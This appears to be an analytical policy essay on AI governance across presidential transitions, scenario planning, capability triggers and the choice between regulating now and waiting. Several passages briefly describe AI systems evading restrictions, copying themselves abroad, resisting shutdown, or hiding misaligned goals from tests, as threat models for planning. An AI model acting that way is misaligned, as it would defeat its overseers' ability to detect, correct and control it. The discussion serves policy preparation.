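EPIC has a stronger case on the detail. Trump rescinded NSM-25 together with its "associated guidance", which included a list of AI uses forbidden to security agencies, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. Until they did, agencies had only a general instruction to obey the Constitution and the law, which left a lot to whoever interpreted the law. Horowitz himself doubted that anyone would trust this White House to provide the accountability it had promised.

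Trump also added a requirement that contracts ensure no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also drop suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy. Nguyen reads this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models run lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

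The civilian testers at the former Safety Institute also lost part of their job, though the institute kept its staff and its tests. Biden had addressed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the commerce secretary, among others. Trump left the commerce secretary off his own list of recipients and gave much of the work on testing methods and company partnerships to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department.

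### Do statutes, budgets and staff outlast orders?

The table only partly supports the idea that anything meant to last should be in a statute, a budget or a permanent post. People who work on AI policy often say this because the next president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

An order's legal form determines who can end it, but is little help in predicting whether they will want to. Executive Orders 14110 and 14141 and NSM-25 were all instructions from a president to his own officials, so Trump could have ended each of them on the first day of his second term. They lasted 0, 184 and 501 days into that term, respectively. Biden had earlier left in place two AI orders from Trump's first term, on research and on the government's own use of AI, and his officials built on them.

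Statutes survived better than executive orders, but the evidence is thin. Biden's order 14110, Trump's order 14179 and NSPM-11, and the later "Super Intelligence" order all take their definition of AI from the same 2020 law. A short note beneath that law in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* now records that order 14110 was revoked. But hardly anyone in 2025 wanted to repeal a definition, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models for Trump to contest.

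Statutes that Trump disliked are a better test of what survives a change of administration. In March 2025 he asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. Congress did not, so in August his administration turned much of Intel's subsidy into a stake of about a tenth of the company. The law survived, but Trump used its money in a way that Biden had never proposed. A statute also depends on the executive branch to enforce it, even after the courts have upheld it. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law three days before Trump's inauguration. On his first day, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times.

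Money and staff proved weaker protection than the rule of thumb suggests. Congress has to renew most agency budgets every year. In 2025 the administration cancelled thousands of research grants that earlier officials had awarded, and universities and states sued over many of them. Biden's White House had recruited more than 200 AI specialists, but most were new to government. Federal employees in their first year or two have little protection against dismissal, and the cuts of early 2025 started with them. Any new AI body will also be full of recent recruits, so it will be easier to empty than an old one. Sixteen months after those cuts, in NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to bring in technical AI talent.

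Whether the new team had a use for a measure seems to explain the table better. Trump wanted to beat China, so he kept chip controls and a laboratory that could test Chinese models. He wanted data centres, so he kept the land for them. He saw the reports from American companies as a burden with no benefit, so he dropped them. This explanation rests on a single handover, and it is too easy to decide afterwards what a president found useful. Legal form still had some effect. Congress had required guidance on the government's own AI, so Trump's officials had to write a replacement, but nothing obliged them to replace the reporting duty.

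### The same president can change his mind

By the summer of 2026, Trump's officials wanted some of the information that Biden's order had been collecting. According to Klare, the administration gave AI companies a fair amount of freedom in 2025 and then became more cautious. He attributes the change to evidence of models getting around their restrictions, the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in software. Officials and Anthropic first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon realized that other developers, some of them Chinese, had similar systems or would have them before long.

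On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework to assess what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explains. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and developers may submit those models for government review before release. Biden had required companies to report how their models performed in tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump ended that requirement on the first day of his second term, then asked for a voluntary version a little over 16 months later.

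In the autumn, the White House gained a Super Intelligence Force, the Pentagon gained a committee on advanced AI, and six companies promised internal controls and outside audits in an accord. Trump's position still differs from Biden's. Speeding up adoption remains the first of the four aims in NSPM-11 and the first instruction listed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum. Nguyen doesn't think the memorandum fits either label. He sees a government trying to gain some leverage over the companies that own the systems it depends on, which it did not build and cannot replace.

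A team leaving office in January 2029 might therefore hand over a policy very different from the one its president started with. The next administration could also discard something in its first week and want it back after the first serious incident.

### How a handover works

The Presidential Transition Act of 1963, as amended, sets the timetable for the handover. About six months before an election, the sitting president must create a council to coordinate it, and each agency puts a senior career official in charge of its part. Once nominated, the main candidates can have federal office space and support. They can also submit names for security clearances before election day, so that some advisers can read classified material as soon as the result is known. Agencies must have their briefing papers ready by the start of November.

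After the election, the president-elect sends agency review teams to ask what each department is doing, which decisions are urgent and what is going wrong. Biden sent in about 500 people in 2020, many of them volunteers. The teams can ask for information but cannot give orders, because the outgoing administration keeps all its powers until noon on 20 January.

The handover between administrations depends on both sides cooperating. In 2020 the Trump administration did not release the money and access for Biden's team until 23 November, nearly three weeks after the vote. In 2024 Trump's own team did not sign the agreement that would let its people into the agencies until 26 November, which left 55 of the 76 days between election and inauguration. For AI, members of these teams would need to see classified test results and companies' trade secrets, and anyone who had come from an AI company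 would first have to resolve a conflict of interest. Members without a security clearance could not read the classified annex to NSPM-11.

A new president fills roughly 4,000 posts, about 1,300 of which need the Senate's approval. Those nominees complete long financial and security forms, the FBI investigates them, a committee usually holds a hearing, and the Senate votes. The secretaries of defence and commerce normally arrive within weeks, but the under-secretary who would run the chip controls, or the director of the institute that houses the government's civilian AI testers, may take much longer.

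### Two doublings before the team is in place

Suppose a new president's choice for one of these jobs is confirmed six months after inauguration, roughly the average wait for Biden's nominees. The 74 days between the 2028 election and the inauguration add 2.4 months, so the official would start work about 8.4 months after the election.

One common measure of AI progress is task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, often half the time. In 2026 both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of about four months. If that rate still held in 2028, then

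8.4 ÷ 4 = 2.1 doublings, and 2^2.1 ≈ 4.3

If AI could do a week's work on election day, it could do about a month's work by the time a new official arrived. Her briefing papers from early November would describe a much weaker system than the one available to her.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, there would be only 1.2 doublings, and the week of work would grow to a little over two weeks. Trends of this kind can also break before 2028. A longer task length doesn't mean the danger has grown by the same factor, since a model might get four times better at writing software and still be useless to a terrorist.

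There are also people in charge during those six months. The national security adviser and most White House staff need no confirmation and can start at noon on the first day. The law allows acting officials to fill most vacant posts for up to 300 days after a new president arrives, and career staff stay in their jobs. However, acting officials tend to avoid large decisions that their successors might reverse, and other governments and companies know that they are temporary.

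The wait for Senate confirmation might be shorter next time. In September 2025, Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedure so that it could approve many junior nominees in one vote, and they confirmed 48 that month. This helps a president whose party controls the Senate, but a president facing a hostile majority could wait longer than six months.

### What a hostile successor would still use

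Policies that an outgoing administration rushes out before it leaves are easier for a successor that disagrees to undo. Biden issued both the diffusion rule and the data-centre order less than a week before he left office, so no agency had built its routine around them and no company had invested because of them. Late rules are also vulnerable under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets a new Congress cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the old one by a simple majority in each chamber, if the president agrees. The agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so a badly timed rule can leave the government with fewer options than it had before.

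Test methods have survived better. The former Safety Institute's staff could use what they had learned from American models to examine DeepSeek, because a test for hacking ability works regardless of the tester's views on regulation. Test results also stay useful. A new team that doubts a model can find flaws in hospital software will learn more from earlier models' month-by-month results on the same test than from a policy paper.

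Keeping measures separate also helps them survive. Order 14110 filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and covered reports on bioweapons tests along with civil rights, unions and privacy. Trump's team objected to much of that, and he revoked the whole order in one line. NSM-25 dealt only with national security and lasted far longer, although it may just have attracted less attention. A plain name probably helps too. Lutnick renamed the Safety Institute and continued its work, but a hostile minister might find it easier to close an office whose name sounds like the other party's slogan.

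Nguyen wants Congress to use the annual defence and intelligence bills to write into law the measures in NSPM-11 that work, including funding for independent testing and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Horowitz also wants Congress to watch the issue closely, partly because he doesn't trust the executive to restrain itself. Their advice is most useful while both parties still want something from the bills, because a president who waits until after losing an election has only a few weeks left and very little to offer in negotiations.

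A reasonable objection is that voters who choose a new president may well be choosing to end the old one's AI policy, and an outgoing team that makes its policy hard to undo is overriding them. The policy might also be wrong. If Congress had put Biden's reporting thresholds in a statute, officials would have had to apply a 2023 figure to 2026 models, and changing it would have taken 60 votes in the Senate.

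The objection is much weaker against leaving behind the means to act. The minister in the first section, for example, has to deal with a model that attackers are using against hospitals. An outgoing team could leave her successor a short unclassified file containing a legal opinion on who can order the model's withdrawal, a draft order with the company's name left blank, night-time telephone numbers for the people at each company who can switch a model off, and a list of the hospitals that use it. The file would not commit the new president to anything. A successor who thinks AI risk is exaggerated could ignore it and still use it if an attack happened.

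## How can a government plan without knowing what is coming?

An outgoing team that writes an emergency file for its successors has to decide which emergencies to include. The possibilities include an attack on hospitals, a model copying itself onto rented computers abroad, and a model helping someone make a pathogen. AI progress might also stall, leaving the government with expensive specialists who have little to do. Governments usually choose what to prepare for by estimating how likely each event is, but experts cannot agree on how likely these are.

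Planning specialists call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Officials list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each event is, and prepare for those that score highest. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an early version of Britain's National Security Risk Assessment that gave the greatest weight to more likely and more damaging risks. Under the alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", officials choose options that should work acceptably across many possible futures and agree beforehand which developments would make them change course.

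### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They estimated a 3% chance of a flu pandemic each year, based on the three in the twentieth century, and 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year. That overstates the average, since it treats every flu pandemic as the worst case, but it shows why flu ranked highest.

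Officials had also written a scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu. In 2019 they assumed that it would kill 200 people, against 820,000 for flu, because they had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Even if they had thought such an outbreak certain to happen every year, its score would have been only 200, so better probabilities could not have moved it up the list. The ranking failed because nobody had written a scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu.

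The *Module 1 report* of Britain's official Covid inquiry (Hallett, 2024) found that the government had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for flu, and virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. Planners had treated mass infection as inevitable, so they had not built a system for testing people and tracing their contacts that could expand quickly. They also had not assessed the risks of a lockdown. Lockdown was part of the reason the economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020. Successive risk assessments had said that a national plan for SARS existed, but the inquiry asked for it, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

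SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do, so Hallett rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid was a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, made a better defence when she said that no government could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. But planners did not have to guess the disease, because a tracing service that could expand in weeks would have helped against many infections. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised ministers to set priorities by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is often too hard to judge.

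AI fits the old method even less well, partly because officials look only a short way ahead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Its sources for this date from 2018 and 2021, and the horizon has changed over time. Before 2019 the government kept two assessments, one looking five years ahead and the other 20. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* in January 2023, the astronomer Lord Rees complained that the published likelihoods covered only the next two years and said that planning should look perhaps 20 years ahead. The same day, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that ministers did not seem willing to commit to more than five.

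An AI risk assessment written today with a two-year limit would stop in December 2028 and leave out an automated coder that arrived in mid-2030, Lifland's median forecast. A five-year limit would include it. The UK also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* sets out ministers' plan to publish the next edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as July 2029.

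In 2021, a House of Lords committee advised the government to stop trying to forecast separate risks and to prepare more generally, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. Another Lords committee has since found little improvement. Its report of 16 November 2026 called British emergency planning "out of date, underfunded and untested", according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). Existing plans deal with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and don't adequately cover emergencies that trigger one another. The committee wants a coherent strategy within six months, The National reports. It also wants the law to require public and private bodies to run regular stress tests, according to Raj's *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (2026).

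### Testing a plan against many futures

Bank regulators already use a version of monitor-and-adapt. In a stress test, they check whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and they don't need to know how likely the recession is. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers work similarly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed one of the best-known methods, Robust Decision Making, in the early 2000s. To illustrate its five steps, suppose a British minister wants to protect hospitals from attackers who use AI.

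She starts by listing her options, which include a legal power to order a company to withdraw a model, funding for hospitals to keep paper backups, and funding for a team that repairs vulnerable software quickly.

Next, her officials generate many futures. In fields with good computer models, such as water supply, analysts can run thousands of combinations of rainfall, population and cost. Nobody has a model of AI's effects that would justify this, so officials have to rely on written scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five:

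- In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI little autonomy, and defences mostly keep up with attackers.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download become almost as good as the companies' private ones, and misuse spreads.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards.
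- In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable but replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and some systems have hidden goals and control over critical infrastructure.

The office built its original set of futures in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13. For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the narratives. It does not estimate how likely any of the futures is. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against the futures.

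The third step is to find where each option fails. If an American company obeyed a British order, the withdrawal order would probably work in Transformation Economy, where a few companies run the leading models on their own servers. It fails in Open Frontier, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It may also fail in Take-Off, where the system resists control. In Slow Burn the minister would seldom need it, but there would be very little downside to having it.

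She then revises the plan. Adding the software-repair team makes Open Frontier less dangerous, and paper backups help if a system won't shut down. Her officials test the new combination against all five futures, and they keep revising and testing until she is willing to accept the remaining failures. Researchers have tested a set of European policy options against five futures in much the same way.

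The last step is to set signposts, which are developments that would show which scenario is happening. The minister's officials might track how long downloadable models take to match the hacking skill of the best private model. If the delay fell below six months, the government would move money from enforcing withdrawal orders to defending hospitals from cyberattacks.

### A worked example of regret

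Testing options this way shows in which futures each one fails, but a minister may still have to choose between options that fail in different futures. One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets. Suppose a government can wait, build capacity (hire testers and draft emergency powers), or impose strict licensing (no company may train a powerful model without permission). AI progress might plateau, continue gradually or become fast. These losses are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

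| Option | Plateau | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | 15 | 20 |

The regret of an option is its loss in a given future minus the smallest loss the government could have had in that future:

regret = loss − smallest loss in the same column

The smallest losses are 0, 10 and 20, so waiting has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80 if progress is fast.

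| Option | Plateau | Gradual | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building capacity. A minister who can estimate how likely each future is can check this choice. Even if she rules out a fast future, waiting has a lower expected loss than building capacity only if she thinks a plateau is more than about 86% likely.

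But the table assumes that the government uses its capacity in time. Suppose the testers find the danger, but officials take three months to issue the order, and the loss in the fast future rises from 40 to 60. The regret becomes 60 − 20 = 40, so strict licensing, with a regret of 30, becomes the better choice. This happens once the loss exceeds 50. A country whose senior AI officials start work more than eight months after an election, like the American appointee in the earlier example, can't assume the loss will stay at 40.

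Regret also has a well-known weakness as a guide, because adding an option that would never be chosen can change which of the others comes out best. If a fourth option, halting all training, has losses of 60, 40 and 5, its largest regret is 60, so it would never be chosen under this rule. But including it lowers the smallest loss in the fast column from 20 to 5. That raises the largest regret of building capacity to 35, while that of licensing stays at 30, so licensing becomes the best choice. Even without the fourth option, a minister who only wanted to limit her worst possible loss would pick licensing, since its highest loss is 30 and that of building capacity is 40.

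So the method isn't enough to make the decision, but it shows the minister that she has to find out whether her government could act quickly enough to keep the loss below 50.

### What would a government have to be able to do?

Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in the summer of 2026 for a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, and they tried to work out which abilities are worth having across many AI crises. They considered four classes of threat. For each one they chose three axes with two possible values, so that their scenarios would differ as much as possible:

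| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many actors have access | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun improving itself |
| Power concentration | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor has or lacks authority | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biological harm | Intended or not | With or without authority | Few or many actors have access |
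| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not | Few or many actors have access | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes give eight combinations for each class and 32 in all, but the finished library holds slightly under 30 scenarios. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the most severe. They wanted to avoid what happened in the United States in the 2000s, when 12 of the 15 official disaster scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of national capabilities.

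The researchers then listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off a model that people are already using. For every scenario, a rater first passes the capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for it? (applicable)
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? (deployable)
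- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place? (necessary)

Each measure below has two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). Externalities are the harm the measure itself does, from 1 (money and effort) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk). Each scenario also has a severity of 1 (national), 2 (global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

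A government can then apply whichever of five decision rules suits its priorities. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule.

| Rule | What the capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Be applicable, score at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities |
| Decisive-only | Score 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities |
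| Do-no-harm | Score at least 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities |
| Load-bearing | Be necessary and score at least 2 for effectiveness |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, counting only scenarios of severity 3 |

Each rule is a set of conditions, not an average, so under the first three rules a measure's effectiveness cannot make up for severe harm. "No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the table of losses, where a no-regret option would have only zeros in its row, and none of the three options did. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term for investments that would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears.

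Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But mobilising institutions met the decisive-only rule in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model met it in 32%, the most of any capability.

Governments could improvise only one of the capabilities the team rated. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could do unprepared was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. These differences seem plausible, because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, but few officials have had to shut down an AI system that was resisting them.

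These results rest on very little evidence. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They say they aren't strongly committed to the ranking. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 five-part assessments for each full set of opinions. They tried using language models as extra raters, but say someone would have to check those ratings against expert judgement before using them.

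The ratings may also overstate the value of coordination, because raters assumed that everything needed for the step after each capability was already in place. When they judged whether mobilising institutions would help, they assumed that someone could carry out the containment those institutions ordered. A government that built only the coordination would have no one to carry it out.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and check which laboratories, vendors and foreign regulators officials could reach. These steps take little enough effort to be worth taking even on weak evidence. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid, governments put together such networks of contacts only after the trouble had started. Britain could do this work through its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which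 in 2026 covered all 23 of its official emergency-response capabilities. But nobody in the government has the job of working out which capabilities AI would add to the list.

### Who decides that a trigger has been crossed?

A government can use the ratings to decide what it should be able to do, and triggers to decide when to do it. AI companies use a form of trigger called an if-then commitment. A company might promise that if its model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until its safeguards pass a test. The company decides in advance what it will do, without having to predict when the model will reach that capability. Karnofsky set out the idea in 2024 with governments in mind, though so far mainly companies have adopted it.

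An if-then commitment means little unless someone can establish that its condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ widely and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition makes this problem worse. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, makes any slowdown depend partly on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should be able to harmonise, check and enforce these commitments.

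Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report of April 2026, give two examples of developments that should make a government reassess its plans. One is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. (Three language models did most of the drafting of this report, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text.)

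An outside laboratory could test for the first with a set of secret projects and a few weeks of computing time. The second is much harder to check because the companies hold the data on who or what does the research, and they may not want competitors or regulators to see it. They could also dispute what counts as automation. For example, if an engineer approves 200 lines of code that an AI wrote, the AI could be credited with all of the work or most of it. A company that expects restrictions at 50% automation also has a good reason to report a lower figure.

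A government that sets a trigger has to name the body that verifies it before anyone has a stake in the result. The company's own staff know the model best but work for the firm the trigger would restrain. An outside auditor has the same problem if the company pays for the audit. Government testers are more independent, but those in the United States see models only under voluntary agreements. The Sarma report argues that models have to be checked for dangerous abilities before release, which requires trusted access to them. Officials would also need a rule for unclear results, since a test can show that a model has a skill but can't prove that it lacks one. Without such a rule, the government and the company can argue about the threshold for months. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a dangerous threshold lies can prevent countries from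 acting together.

Researchers also disagree about whether triggers should work automatically. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to decide in advance which capabilities or incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension of their own use of AI. He intends the scheme to work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but he built it from existing reports and has not tested it. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" because they doubt that anyone can specify the right threshold, or the right response, so far ahead. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

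Both are partly right, because a trigger can set off a procedure without determining its outcome. Crossing a threshold could automatically require a company to show its results to government testers within 48 hours and a minister to publish a decision within two weeks. The minister would be free to decide that nothing more is necessary. This would be harder to ignore than a monitoring report, and a badly chosen threshold would lead only to a few unnecessary meetings. An automatic ban would make sense only where the test is very reliable and delay could be disastrous.

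Different policies also need different triggers. In the Sarma report, what a model can do in a test triggers security measures, while measurable job losses trigger help for workers. But the systems that deliver this help take years to build and have to exist before the losses appear.

### Which preparations would be ready in time?

Sarma and colleagues try to separate preparations worth making on any timetable from those that depend on a date. The first group includes technical experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and international forums, none of which depends on a particular design of AI. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, while leaving workers to adjust for now does so mainly if it is not.

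Some heads of leading companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The report warns that if they are right, many of the preparations it describes "may not mature in time". It therefore recommends starting immediately and giving priority to whatever a government can do quickly.

The rough formula from the earlier worked example shows how much speed matters. With m again as the number of years to the median, the chance that a preparation taking L years is finished first is

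P(ready in time) = 2^(−L/m)

If the median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is mid-2028, m is about 1.57 years. Drafting an emergency order and naming the officials who would use it might take six months, which gives an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. The chance falls to 41% for a testing institute that takes two years to staff, and to 11% for a new benefits system that takes five years. With a median of mid-2050, the chances are 99%, 94% and 86%. A government that accepts the later date can do these jobs in almost any order, but one that takes the earlier date seriously should do the shortest jobs this winter.

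A government need not drop its long projects, because some may be useful even if they are never finished. A testing institute with half its planned staff is better than none, although an unfinished statute has no effect.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against planning mainly for early dates. Money and staff devoted to speculative dangers are not available for present ones. Rules written in a hurry can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, the argument for planning early can justify almost any amount of spending. This case is stronger against licensing than against drafting an order without issuing it.

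### Who chooses the futures?

An option that looks robust may be robust only against the futures that the scenario writers thought of. The 2019 pandemic assessment failed in this way. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) described five futures: Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife Edge and AI Disappoints. None of these sounds like a future in which things go well. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

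The five new British futures have a different bias, since they all assume that AI keeps improving. Even at the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026, and in Slow Burn it writes nearly all code. A department that wanted to test its plan against a halt in progress would need other scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, which by Xavier's account run from a plateau to accelerating progress, and the OECD did not think the evidence ruled out any of them. The crises written by Mengesha and colleagues lean further toward rapid progress. All of them fit at least two of the five British futures, but only 14% fit Slow Burn, and they match Take-Off better, probably in part because people who study extreme risks wrote them.

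Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the bias. If a library has eight scenarios about loss of control and one about a stalled technology, counting each scenario equally gives loss of control eight times as much weight as a stall. Mengesha and colleagues admit this, and that a different team would have produced different futures. Their answer is to publish the axes beforehand so that critics can see what is missing. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that officials label their assumptions as assumptions and ask whose interests each one serves. An AI company gains if ministers assume that progress will continue, because its products then look indispensable. A safety charity may gain from the same assumption when it raises money.

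A practical safeguard is to have people who disagree write some of the scenarios. A department could ask an economist who expects AI progress to level off and a researcher who expects it to accelerate sharply to write three scenarios each, then test its options against all six. Hardly any option will do well in every scenario, but the failures will be harder to dismiss as the product of one group's opinions.

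### Are robust options strong enough for the worst case?

A measure that does acceptably well in every future is usually mild, and the worst future may call for something much stronger. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues supports this objection, because mobilising institutions was useful in almost every scenario but decisive in almost none. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government with 11 might fail as completely as one with none. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 was indispensable and nothing the researchers rated was decisive, which suggests that an emergency response could do little in some futures.

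The researchers recommend protecting against the worst cases separately and at low cost. They found that only the existential scenarios required the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. On this view, a government should build the broadly useful capabilities first and add these four as insurance. Supporters of radical optionality, who want governments to build the means for strong action long before deciding to take it, would spend much more on that insurance.

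This is partly sensible, but the precautions may be difficult to arrange and dangerous to have. To contain computing power, officials have to know where the large data centres are, have the legal right to enter or disconnect them, and practise doing it with companies that may not want to cooperate. Many of those data centres are in other countries. A government could also use the same powers to disable its opponents' systems, and power concentration is one of the four threats the researchers list. The case for having these powers depends on how likely the worst future is, which the method was designed to avoid estimating. A minister deciding whether to adopt them therefore has to judge that probability, and she should be open about doing so.

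## Should governments regulate now, wait, or build capacity first?

Ministers have to choose a policy even if they are unsure how likely the worst future is, because doing nothing is also a choice. Some people want governments to rely on existing law until the dangers of AI are clearer. Others want strict limits now, before a company builds something that nobody can undo. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments hold off on strict rules while quickly acquiring the information, staff and powers they would need to regulate well later.

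### The case for waiting

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which government would enforce existing laws and help companies agree on voluntary standards. A developer could release a model without asking for permission, but a bank that used it to discriminate would still break the law.

One argument for waiting is that early rules tend to target the wrong thing. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it irrelevant. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The governor vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, California would have needed a new law to change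 the $100 million threshold.

Early rules can also do damage for decades. Critics of regulation say that strict rules made nuclear power too expensive to compete, so countries burned more fossil fuel. Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from the resulting air pollution, although they don't share Thierer's conclusion about AI.

Some people who expected dangerous AI still thought strict rules should wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, hoping the evidence would help legislators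 write better rules later. Amodei changed his mind about waiting after Mythos showed how good models had become at finding software flaws.

### The case for restricting AI now

Waiting works only if warning signs appear early enough to act on, and Kokotajlo doubts that they will. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that a very capable AI with aims its makers never intended might hide them until it no longer had to. Tests would find nothing wrong, so regulators would learn little about the most important failure from years of experience with well-behaved models. He also thinks time is short, with a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. He doubts that human researchers working alone could make superintelligence safe even in a decade.

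*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how countries could delay building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

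Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states keep developing AI. This objection is weaker against an agreement that includes China. They also argue that delay could itself be catastrophic, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The second argument is harder to answer because nobody can measure either the danger or the benefit.

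A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Restricting AI now is better than waiting a few years if

p × e × H > (1 − q) × C

where p is the chance that the harm strikes during the wait, H is its cost, and e is the share of it that early rules would prevent. C is the cost of early rules if they turn out to be unnecessary, and q is the chance that they turn out to be necessary.

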